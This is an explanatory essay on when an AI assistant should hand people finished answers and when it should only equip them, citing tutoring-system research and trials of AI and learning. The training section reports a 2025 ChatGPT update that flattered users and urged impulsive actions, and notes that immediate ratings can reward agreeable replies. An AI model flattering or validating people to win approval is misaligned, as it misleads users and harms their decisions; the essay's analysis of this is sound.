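# When an AI assistant should direct a person and when it should only equip them

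## What is the difference between directing a person and equipping them?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that uses a large language model to answer requests in ordinary language. It can help a person in roughly two ways. Directing means settling the matter for them by giving a finished answer, a recommendation or an instruction, or by doing the task itself. Equipping means leaving them to solve the problem or make the decision, and giving them something to do it with, such as a hint, a question, an explanation, a method or a set of considerations.

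Neither directing nor equipping is better in general. Someone who asks a pharmacist whether to take a pill with food just wants the answer, while someone who asks a piano teacher about a hard passage wants to learn to play it. The pharmacist and the teacher know which kind of help their job calls for, but an AI assistant gets both kinds of request, often in the same words. *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how students ask chatbots for help, points out that people treat the same chatbot both as a tutor and as an assistant they can hand work to.

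### A scale of help

Directing and equipping are the two ends of a scale. Suppose someone has a script that fits a linear regression, which estimates how one quantity (the price of a flat) varies with others (its floor area, age and district). The script stops with an error because the district column contains names and the fitting routine accepts only numbers. The usual fix is to replace that column with several columns of zeros and ones, one for each district except a baseline district. The table shows the scale for this script and for a person wondering whether to leave a job.

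| Form of help | The failing script | The job |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The assistant holds back while the person tries | The assistant lets the person write the problem out |
| A question | What kind of values does the district column hold? | What would have to change for you to want to stay? |
| A hint | The routine accepts only numbers | Separate what you dislike about the work from what you dislike about your manager |
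| A worked example | A different dataset, with a colour column turned into zeros and ones | How someone else set out a similar choice |
| Options with their considerations | Drop the column or recode it, and what each does to the model | Stay, leave now, or search first, with the money and risk in each |
| A recommendation | Recode it | Leave, but find another post first |
| A full answer | The corrected lines of code | A complete plan, with a date for giving notice |
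| The task done | The assistant edits the file, runs it and returns the results | The assistant writes the resignation letter and sends it |

Research on programming courses uses a similar scale of help. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) covers conceptual hints, pseudo-code (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), partial code, worked examples and direct answers. Help that looks like code is easier to act on but comes closer to giving away the answer.

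The steps are not evenly spaced, and the position of some depends on how the assistant carries them out. If a worked example uses data with the same layout as the person's own, the person can copy it and change a column name, so they have in effect received the full answer. With less similar data, they have to work out which parts correspond. Similarly, an assistant that lists one drawback for one option and six for another has more or less made a recommendation.

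The distinction also depends on which problem one has in view. If a student interpreting a regression asks what a coefficient is, an explanation settles that question but leaves the student to interpret the regression. Jin and colleagues think direct answers suit facts that mainly need memorising, and hints suit work the student can reason through. So it is much more useful to ask whether a reply settles the problem the person came to solve or decide than whether it contains any answers.

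The distinction depends on who solves the problem or makes the decision, not on tone. A warm message can still be a directive, as in "You've been so patient, and I think you deserve to hand in your notice this week." The reply "Your script is wrong. Print the column types and read the error message" is curt, but it equips the person to make the repair themselves. Likewise, an assistant that softens its recommendations with "perhaps" is no less directive.

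### An output, a skill and a decision

Three people ask an AI assistant for help. The first is a student whose regression script fails two days before an exam. The second is an office worker who has the same script and the same error, and whose manager wants the figures by five o'clock. The third asks whether to leave a job.

The student and the office worker may well paste in the same error message and type "fix this". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their final goals. Both people immediately want working code, but their final goals differ. The office worker wants the figures the code produces, and will be no worse off at five o'clock for not knowing how the fix works.

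The student needs a skill, because there will be no assistant on the exam, and the question may well be why the repair leaves one district out. If every district had its own column, those columns would add up to one in every row. That would duplicate the constant term in the regression, so the coefficients would have no unique values. The corrected code may handle this with a single setting, and a student could submit a working script without noticing it. A good output is therefore weak evidence of skill. *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), which compares styles of AI help for people who write mathematics problems, likewise warns about its own measures that a better product made with support does not show greater ability to work alone.

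*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) presents "scaffold, do not substitute" as a challenge for AI systems as a whole, where scaffolding is the teacher's word for support that leaves the learner to do the work. The principle seems right for the student, but it is too broad to apply to every use of AI. At half past four, even thoughtful questions about column types would delay the office worker in getting the figures.

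Askell and colleagues set a more flexible standard in the constitution, and use nearly the same example. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. The words "on reflection" matter because the student at midnight may want only the code, and regret it in the exam room. But an assistant could also use those words to justify overruling anyone based on what it assumes they really want. The constitution warns against making too many assumptions of that kind and against paternalism.

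Whether to leave a job depends on the person's values. An assistant can supply the relevant facts, such as the notice period or how many months the savings would last. But greater expertise wouldn't settle how much boredom the person should accept in exchange for security.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a conversation can go wrong for someone in this position, and calls the risk "disempowerment potential". The person may come away with a false belief (that nobody in the industry is hiring, say), adopt a value judgment that isn't their own (that salary matters more than evenings at home), or act against their values. The action can go wrong even when the person's beliefs and values are intact. In the paper's example, someone who cares about a forest and is short of time has an AI draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't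 reflect their actual position. An AI-drafted resignation letter could misrepresent someone in the same way.

Directing a person is not harmful in itself on this account, because Sharma and colleagues hold that neither deference nor losing a skill is inherently a problem. A navigator who uses GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars has lost nothing they need to see the world accurately or act on their own values. By that standard, the office worker never has to learn about regression.

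Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, are more worried. Calculators weaken a narrow skill and are highly reliable. Language models, they argue, could weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together, in areas where the models are not yet reliably correct. The concern about reliability loses force as models improve, but I think the concern about judgment is stronger and holds up better, because people need judgment to decide when to trust the assistant.

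Real requests mix these wants. The person with the job may decide to leave and then want a letter (an output), or want to practise the conversation with the manager (a skill). Three bodies of research each take up part of the problem:

- Research on tutoring software contributes the assistance dilemma, the problem of when to give help and when to withhold it, which arises, as LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* explains, because too little help can leave students floundering and too much can keep lasting memories from forming.
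- Self-determination theory, a psychology of motivation, contributes the idea of autonomy support, which means guiding people so that they act from reasons they accept as their own.
- Research on automation contributes an account of how people come to check a usually reliable machine less (automation complacency), and of two opposite errors, accepting its advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) and rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

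### How training shapes the kind of help an assistant gives

An assistant's usual place on the scale depends heavily on its training. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it. They then train it to imitate good replies, which people or existing models write, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If the example replies to "fix this" contain fixed code, the model will tend to reply with fixed code too. Next, people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one, a task that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 lists among the jobs of its paid workers. Developers can use many such choices to train a preference model, which gives any reply a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),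 where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals (which can include a preference model) rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI also considers whether replies are correct and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a written specification of intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target to train toward and evaluate against, and says that no training process covers every situation. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to produce practice conversations, replies that fit the document, and rankings of possible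 replies, all of which can train later models.

One candidate reply to the student contains the corrected code, and another asks what kind of values the district column holds. A person comparing them with a broken script on the screen will probably choose the code. The preference model is then trained to score that reply higher, and reinforcement learning makes replies like it more common. The student's exam result plays no part in this training. Worse, if the office worker typed the same words, the preference model would have to rank the two replies the same way for both people, because its input would be identical.

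Part of the problem is timing. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers often collect feedback before people have acted on a reply, checked its claims or met the consequences. Training over several turns of conversation doesn't solve this by itself, because it generally looks ahead only to later turns, and outcomes such as an exam result come after the conversation ends. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with hindsight, treats an immediate rating as the person's guess about how things will turn out, so a model can learn to get favourable guesses without producing good outcomes. *Position* (2026), a paper on assistants and well-being, adds that single-session labels are cheap to collect, while longer-term outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals.

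An April 2025 update to ChatGPT gives some idea of what immediate approval can reward. Among other changes, OpenAI trained the model with an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company blamed the combination of changes rather than the ratings alone, but judged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. This was a failure of honesty more than of teaching, but someone who half wants to quit a job may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls quitting brave, long before finding out whether quitting was a good idea.

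Immediate ratings still have some value. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a quick rating is a fairly good measure for the office worker, who can soon see whether the script runs. Written specifications can also help the student. If the student has mentioned the exam, a model that ranks replies by the constitution may put the question above the code. But the model is judging only how helpful each reply looks. To learn whether the question did help, a developer would need to know what the student could do two days later without the assistant, which a rating of the reply doesn't show.

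## What have tutoring systems shown about when to give help and when to withhold it?

Designers of tutoring software have studied when to give help and when to withhold it since the 1980s. They routinely test students before and after they use the software, so researchers can see whether the help taught them anything, which ratings of a chatbot's replies don't measure. Much of the evidence comes from Cognitive Tutors, a family of programs developed from research at Carnegie Mellon University that teach subjects such as algebra, geometry and programming.

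### How a Cognitive Tutor works

A Cognitive Tutor contains a model of the skill it teaches, written as many small if-then rules. One algebra rule might be "If the goal is to find x and the equation adds 3 to the x term, subtract 3 from both sides." The model also has rules for common mistakes, such as subtracting 3 from one side only. When the student enters a step, the program searches for a rule that would produce it. If it finds a correct rule, it accepts the step. If it finds a mistaken one, it can show a message about that mistake. If it finds none, it marks the step wrong.

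The student can also press a help button to get a series of hints, which begin with a reminder of the goal, move on to the principle that applies, and end with a "bottom-out hint" that gives the answer. A student who keeps clicking can reach the answer in a few seconds.

Meanwhile the program estimates whether the student has mastered each skill, using a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It treats a skill as something the student either has or lacks, and keeps a probability that they have it. Suppose that probability is 0.30. Students who have the skill still slip on 10% of steps, and students who lack it guess right on 20%. Now the student gets a step right. Either they had the skill and didn't slip (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27), or they lacked it and guessed (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14). The new estimate is the first possibility's share of the total:

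0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

The student may also have learned the skill by working on the step. If the chance of that is 0.15, the estimate rises again:

0.66 + (0.34 × 0.15) ≈ 0.71

After a wrong answer, the same calculation would have given about 0.05, rising to 0.19 after allowing for the chance that the student learned from the problem. Two more correct answers would raise the estimate from 0.71 to 0.93 and then 0.99. Tutoring systems commonly count a skill as mastered at 0.95 and then stop setting problems on it.

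The result depends heavily on the guess rate. If half of the students without the skill could guess the answer, the first correct step would raise the estimate only to 0.44, before accounting for any learning from that step. Designers can estimate such numbers because many students work through the same steps.

### The assistance dilemma

In a 2007 review of experiments with these tutors, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who helped develop them, called the choice between giving and withholding information the assistance dilemma. Giving information saves time and supplies things students wouldn't have worked out alone, but they may forget it. Withholding it makes them produce the idea themselves, which tends to make it easier to remember, and shows them what they don't know, but they may flounder or practise a mistake.

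The experiments they reviewed varied the help in several ways:

- **Immediate feedback.** College students learning the programming language LISP finished their exercises much faster when the tutor flagged errors at once. But immediate correction takes away the chance to see what an error leads to. In a tutor for spreadsheet formulas, students learned more when the program let them make a reasonable error, see the wrong result and repair it.
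- **Explanatory hints.** In geometry, messages about the goal a student had overlooked helped more than messages that only marked the step wrong.
- **Self-explanation.** Some geometry students had to name the theorem behind each step. They solved fewer problems in the same time but understood the material better. This doesn't work everywhere, however. Adding similar prompts to a tutor for English articles ("a", "an" and "the") produced no better learning than ordinary practice.
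- **Worked examples.** A Cognitive Tutor already offers hints, so it isn't obvious that examples add anything. In chemistry lessons, alternating examples with tutored problems taught students about as much as tutored problems alone, but in less time.

Koedinger and Aleven warned against reading this list as a case for giving more information. A Cognitive Tutor already withholds a lot, because the student has to attempt nearly every step. Adding explanations to that practice is very different from replacing it with them. Self-explanation prompts are also as much a demand on the student as a form of help.

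LearnLab, a research centre on the science of learning, sees the dilemma of when to give help as central to the "education wars" between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. It expects neither side to win, and proposes breaking help down into separate dimensions, such as the timing of feedback or the ratio of examples to problems, then finding the best level of each for a given goal and what the student already knows.

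### A formula for the right amount of help

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula across multiple dimensions of instructional assistance*, tried to put this into mathematics. Their formula is:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the chance that the student succeeds at a practice step. Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure, and Sc and Fc are their costs, for example in minutes. L is the expected learning per unit of cost.

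More help usually raises P, but it also lowers Sb, because students learn less from a success that the tutor mostly supplied. The table illustrates this tradeoff with invented numbers. A success takes one minute. A failure takes three minutes and has a benefit of 1, because the student still sees the correction.

| Help | Benefit of a success | Beginner's chance of success | Beginner's learning per minute | Advanced student's chance of success | Advanced student's learning per minute |
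|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 7.6 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 0.95 | 7.0 |
| Full answer | 3 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

Beginners learn more as help increases, but only up to a point, after which more help makes them learn less. This is the upside-down U that Pavlik and Koedinger associate with the dilemma. Advanced students do best with little help.

The formula is only useful if someone can fill in its values before the lesson. Pavlik and Koedinger had done this for the spacing of practice, where researchers can model both forgetting and gain. If a student reviews a foreign word after a minute, they will probably remember it but gain little. If they wait a week, they will gain more if they remember it, but they may well have forgotten it. The work on mixing examples and problems was still in progress, and the idea that the formula extends to many other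 kinds of help was a hypothesis.

There is also some evidence outside the spacing of practice that a middle level of help works best, but it is more limited. In *How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?*, Borek, McLaren and colleagues (2009) had college students use a simulated chemistry laboratory to mix two solutions that would react and reach a target temperature. The students also had to discover that the temperature change is proportional to concentration. One group worked with almost no help. Another could request hints, and saw an error message only when they were far off track. The program gave the third group an instruction before every step, and rejected even correct steps if they departed from its own path.

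The groups did not differ on test questions close to the practice problem. The group with hints on request did best on conceptual questions, which fits the upside-down U. However, technical faults had removed 63 students from the two groups that got help. That left only 16 in the hints-on-request group, compared with 47 in the group that worked alone. The program also split the problem into subtasks for both helped groups, so hints were not the only difference between them and the group that worked alone.

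### Novices, experts and fading

The advanced student in the table loses a little from moderate help. Psychologists call the more general pattern, in which guidance that helps beginners can become useless or harmful as people learn more, the expertise reversal effect. In a 2001 study by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues, trade apprentices either studied worked examples or solved problems. The inexperienced apprentices learned more from the examples, but once they had more experience, they learned more from solving problems.

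The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new items at a time. A beginner with a regression script has to keep track of the error message, the column types and the purpose of the code at once, and an example leaves them less to track. Someone who has recoded fifty such columns sees "text column, needs recoding" as a single familiar item. A long explanation gives that person more to process, because they have to read it and check it against what they already know.

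This reversal doesn't always appear. In chemistry lessons that compared worked examples with several kinds of practice problem, the worked examples took the least time and effort, and students' prior knowledge didn't affect which material suited them. Borek and colleagues even found that better-prepared students gained more understanding with hints available than similar students did with almost no help. But those students could ignore the hints, whereas a reader can't easily ignore an explanation that comes before what they need. So for experts, making help optional may matter more than removing it.

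Fading applies the same idea to one person over time. A regression tutor might start with a complete worked example, recoding a colour column and interpreting the coefficients itself. It leaves the interpretation to the student in the next example, then the recoding as well, and eventually supplies only the data. Because the student takes over one step at a time, they never have to jump from reading solutions to producing them.

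A fixed schedule will be too fast for some students and too slow for others. Adaptive fading can instead use an estimate like the 0.71 above to remove a step once the student seems to have mastered it. Pavlik and Koedinger list adaptive fading among the cases where fitting help to the individual had already shown benefits.

### Should learners struggle first?

Fading starts with a lot of help, and Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known argument for this in 2006. They argued that a novice who has to find a solution alone uses working memory to search for the next move and has little left for noticing what kind of problem it is. The novice can even reach the right answer and remember nothing useful about how they got there. Experts can manage with less guidance because they can draw on knowledge in long-term memory. Kirschner and colleagues therefore wanted teachers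 to guide novices fully and explicitly, and to reduce that guidance only once students know enough to guide themselves.

Critics objected to their classification of some methods as minimal guidance. Cindy Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied in 2007 that problem-based learning, one of those methods, usually includes a great deal of support from the teacher. If so, the failures of unguided discovery aren't evidence against problem-based learning.

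Manu Kapur's work on productive failure is a more direct challenge, because it puts problem solving before instruction. In a typical study, students who have never learned about standard deviation get data on several athletes and have to invent a way to measure who is most consistent. Most don't find the standard formula. The teacher then shows what each attempt misses and explains the formula. A comparison group gets the explanation first and solves problems afterwards. Both groups tend to apply the formula about equally well, but the students who started with problems tend to understand it better and transfer it more readily to new problems. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies in 2021 and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for starting with problems.

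The two positions are closer than they look, because Kapur's students also receive full instruction, only later, and their problem is designed so that they can attempt it with what they already know. The failure is productive because it prepares them for the explanation. An assistant that asked the student about the district column, let them try something and then explained the recoding would be doing something similar. Replying to every request with another question would more closely resemble the unguided search that Kirschner and colleagues criticised. The order of attempt and explanation also matters less when there isn't time for both. With an exam in two days, the student can probably spare ten minutes to struggle with a central idea, but not with every error message.

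### Do learners ask for help well?

A help button lets students decide when to get help. This would solve much of the dilemma if they asked for help whenever they needed it and only then.

Many students who use tutoring systems ask for too little help, and others ask for too much. Education Week (2011) reported on an analysis by Ido Roll and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon of how 10th and 11th graders used the help button in mathematics tutors. After one error, 25% asked for help and 75% tried again. Even after five or six attempts, students were more likely to guess again than to ask. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, cites earlier data in which 30% of students' actions were consecutive help requests made too quickly for them to have read the hints.

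In a 2004 study, Aleven and colleagues compared students' actions with a model of good help-seeking and classed 72% of the actions as unproductive. They later revised this first model, and the working version flagged only 17% of actions in a later trial. The 72% therefore reflects a strict definition of good behaviour as well as the students' habits. Those habits do seem to matter, since students with more flagged errors improved less between the two tests (a correlation of −0.42).

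If poor help-seeking causes poor learning, teaching students to seek help better should improve their results. Roll and colleagues tested this with the Help Tutor, an addition to a geometry tutor that displayed messages about how students used help. Students who raced through the hints saw a message recommending that they slow down, and those who kept guessing saw a suggestion to ask for a hint. The first trial had about 60 students. The second had 84, and added a classroom lesson on help-seeking and exercises in which students judged their own ability before starting a topic.

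Students who had worked with the Help Tutor used help more carefully. In the month after the second trial, with the Help Tutor switched off, they spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds in the comparison group. But in both trials they learned about as much geometry as the comparison group. When a paper test offered optional hints, they used them no better than the comparison group, although students in the second trial had become better at describing what a good help-seeker should do.

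Several explanations are possible. Roll and colleagues suggest that students who don't care about geometry may misuse hints and learn little for that same reason, so correcting their hint use wouldn't address the cause. Or students may read a hint for longer without thinking harder about it. The Help Tutor measured how long a hint stayed on the screen, but not what the student did with it. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* raises the possibility that students already know how to seek help well but prefer a correct answer now to learning later. That seems quite plausible for the student at midnight, and a lesson in help-seeking wouldn't change that preference.

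The results led Aleven, Roll and colleagues (2016), in *Help Helps, but only so Much*, to consider on-demand hints about principles less important than they once had, though they still recommended including them.

It can be hard to tell from a tutor's records whether help teaches anything. Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008) tried three methods of analysis in *Does help help?*. Two suggested that help hurts learning, and the third suggested that it helps both with the current problem and in the long term. Beck and colleagues trust the third most because it estimates the student's knowledge and the effect of help together. A simple comparison can mislead because students tend to ask for help with what they find hardest.

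### Can the software decide when to step in?

If students are bad at asking for help, the software could offer it unasked. Razzaq and Heffernan, in *Hints*, compared hints on demand with automatic hints among 72 eighth graders doing algebra. On one topic, students got a hint only when they clicked for it, and on another they got one after every error. The 61 students who completed both parts gained 14 percentage points from the first test to the second with hints on demand, and 4 with automatic hints.

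The difference came from students who asked for many hints. Neither approach was clearly better for students who asked for few, a group that presumably includes those who avoid help. The experiment lasted only one class period, with four practice problems per topic, and the students had used on-demand hints all year, so the automatic ones may have confused them. The estimated effect was 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing (0.02) to 0.74.

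Errors are also a crude signal of when a student needs help. A student who accidentally writes 7 instead of 9 needs a moment to notice it, and a hint only interrupts. A student who has misunderstood slope may need an explanation, and one who lacks the background may need a different lesson. A rule that responds to every error treats these students alike. It also misses students who are making no errors but no progress either, such as one who writes ten valid lines of a logic proof without getting closer to the conclusion.

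*Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance* (Alam, Maniktala and colleagues, 2024) tested a logic-proof tutor that predicts when a student needs help to learn an efficient strategy. The tutor then shows a subgoal, an intermediate statement worth proving next, but the student still has to find the steps that lead to it. Compared with a control group without these features, students who started with low proficiency needed significantly fewer steps to solve the final test problems, and all students avoided help less during training.

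This is probably the most encouraging result on timing, because the benefit appeared in the final test and went to the students who needed it most. But the new tutor both predicted when students needed help and gave them subgoal hints, while the control group had neither adaptive component, so the result doesn't show how much the same hints would have achieved at the wrong moments. Still, taken with the algebra experiment, it suggests that whether software should wait for a request or step in depends on how well it can tell that someone is stuck.

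### What does not carry over to a general assistant

A general assistant could adopt the hint sequences and the fading fairly easily, and developers now train language models specifically as tutors. It would be harder for the assistant to get the information that a Cognitive Tutor uses to choose each hint.

A geometry tutor has a list of the skills in its course and rules for each, but a general assistant has no such list for everything its users might bring. It may well recognise that the student's script needs recoded columns, but it usually has no record of the student's last ten problems of that kind, and no slip or guess rates from thousands of others on the same step. In a chat, the student may also have copied a correct answer from a friend or another assistant. This amounts to a very high guess rate, which, as in the calculation above, makes the answer weaker evidence of mastery.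 Trials of AI assistants with learners can measure skill with a separate test, but the assistant rarely receives the result.

A tutor also works towards a goal that a school has set, such as learning geometry, and L in the formula measures progress towards it. For the office worker with a five o'clock deadline, the benefit of a success is a table of figures, and learning matters little. With that benefit in the formula, the full answer easily scores highest, because it is the most likely to succeed and takes the least time. For the person deciding whether to leave a job, it isn't clear what would count as a success. There is no correct answer for a model to compare their steps with, and no level of mastery after which the help should fade.

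The Help Tutor's standards don't carry over to AI assistants either. By those standards, skipping the explanation and copying the last line of code is an error, which is probably right for the student but wrong for the office worker.

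## What happens to people's skill and persistence after AI helps them?

Researchers usually study how an AI assistant affects people's skills by randomly assigning them to practise a task with or without it. Everyone then takes the same test without the assistant, so the scores reflect what people can do on their own.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be busier, less skilled or more motivated than people who don't. With enough participants, it spreads these differences about evenly across the groups. Knowing what the comparison group did also helps in interpreting the results. If that group practised alone and scored higher, the people with AI learned less than they could have, but they may still know more than when they started.

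### Unrestricted help during practice

The best-known trial of this kind took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand mathematics students into three groups (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). One group practised with textbooks and notes, one with "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and one with "GPT Tutor", which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The practice filled four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

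During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor, which gave hints. On the exam, without AI, the GPT Base students' grades were 17% lower than the textbook group's. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of that loss, but Towle (2026) points out in *What Educational AI Should Refuse To Do* that they didn't produce a gain. Practice grades were therefore a very poor guide to how much students had learned.

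*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults. People in the AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solution to every problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. This also means that wrong advice can't explain the results. The assistant disappeared without warning after 12 practice problems in the first experiment, 11 in the second and 5 in the third, and everyone then tried three more problems alone.

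Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Test problems solved, with AI earlier | Test problems solved, control group | Test problems skipped, with AI earlier | Test problems skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
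| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate of AI's effect. The analysis included only people who solved at least 3 of the 12 practice problems, which those in the AI group could do by copying. This excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone had AI, and similar shares of the two groups then dropped out of the analysis. They also gave the controls a sidebar with solutions they had already seen, and removed it before the test so that both groups had something taken away. The gap fell to 6 points, which is a better estimate for fractions.

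The evidence on persistence is weaker. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments, but in the second, the largest and best controlled of the fraction experiments, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that after an assistant has finished several problems in seconds, working one out by hand feels slower than it used to. People who haven't worked alone may also not find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately. Some people may simply have been annoyed to lose a helper that knew every answer, which is a much bigger loss than losing a sidebar of old solutions. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the skip rate measures how willing people were to make an effort that earned them nothing extra.

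### Taking answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) had mainly taken answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. Those who took answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5%. All these groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

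People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that answers cause the harm and hints are safe. The 37 people who never used it practised without AI help, as the controls did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the controls. Ignoring an assistant can't teach anyone more than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. The people who asked for hints may well have differed in the same ways from those who took answers.

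In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more.

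The AI group didn't save much time in exchange. They averaged about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be chance. The saving was small partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

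| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
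| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

With groups this small, one or two people could change the ranking. The programmers also chose their own approach again, so someone who sends the assistant ten error messages may do so because they are already lost. Still, a simple comparison of answers and hints would miss how two people in the table used the assistant. They took finished code, as the delegators did, and then questioned the assistant until they understood it. If their result holds up in a larger trial, a full answer may do little harm to learning when the person then works through it.

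*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 250 adults who solved a puzzle from Connect Four or Othello with an assistant, then related puzzles alone. The assistant always had the best move available, but it would explain the position, comment on a plan or give the move depending on what the player wrote. Players who put their own thinking into words tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Results were also better when the assistant explained the position and worse when it gave the next move. The study excluded people who seemed skilled at the game, but players who already partly understood a position would still have had more to say about it, so prior understanding may explain some of the link between putting thoughts into words and doing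 better.

These three studies agree, but each compares people who chose different kinds of help. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence for hints because researchers assigned students to GPT Base or GPT Tutor.

### Trials in which people learned more with AI

Unrestricted access to a chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the supervised computer rooms could use AI, and had ordinary ChatGPT open on their computers. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students in the other rooms answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, both groups had forgotten some of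 the material, but the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The essays the AI group wrote without help that week were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

The difference from the Turkish result probably has a lot to do with the task. A student who has ChatGPT solve an equation skips practicing the skill the exam tests, but one who has it explain carbon capture still has to read the explanation, which contains most of what the test covers. Explaining concepts was the most common use of ChatGPT at these computers, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching.

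Even here, how students used the assistant seemed to matter. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the chat logs. About half of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. The students who had it do the work wrote much better essays than the control group on the first day (by 0.54 standard deviations), but their essays a week later were no better. As before, the students chose how to use the AI and were not assigned to these groups.

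There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising from this trial. Students with access to AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the immediate gain. Students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission-test scores gained almost nothing. The students also had little else to do in the laboratory, so both groups studied for about the same time. At home, many people use a chatbot to finish sooner, and the shorter study time may cancel out what they gain per minute.

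André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* had a less favourable result, which lost study time might help to explain. Students learned about AI and machine learning with or without ChatGPT, in conditions close to ordinary coursework, and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less, according to Dolan's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (2026). Dolan adds that such tools can speed up the initial learning. The delay before the test was also more than six times as long as in Contractor and Reyes's trial, so the two results may not conflict.

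Some of the clearest gains come from AI designed to teach. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomised trial in undergraduate physics by Kestin and colleagues, in which the same students learned some material from an AI tutor and some in active-learning classes, and learned more from the tutor. This is impressive because active learning is a well-regarded way of teaching. However, the lessons were short, and the students were tested right after them.

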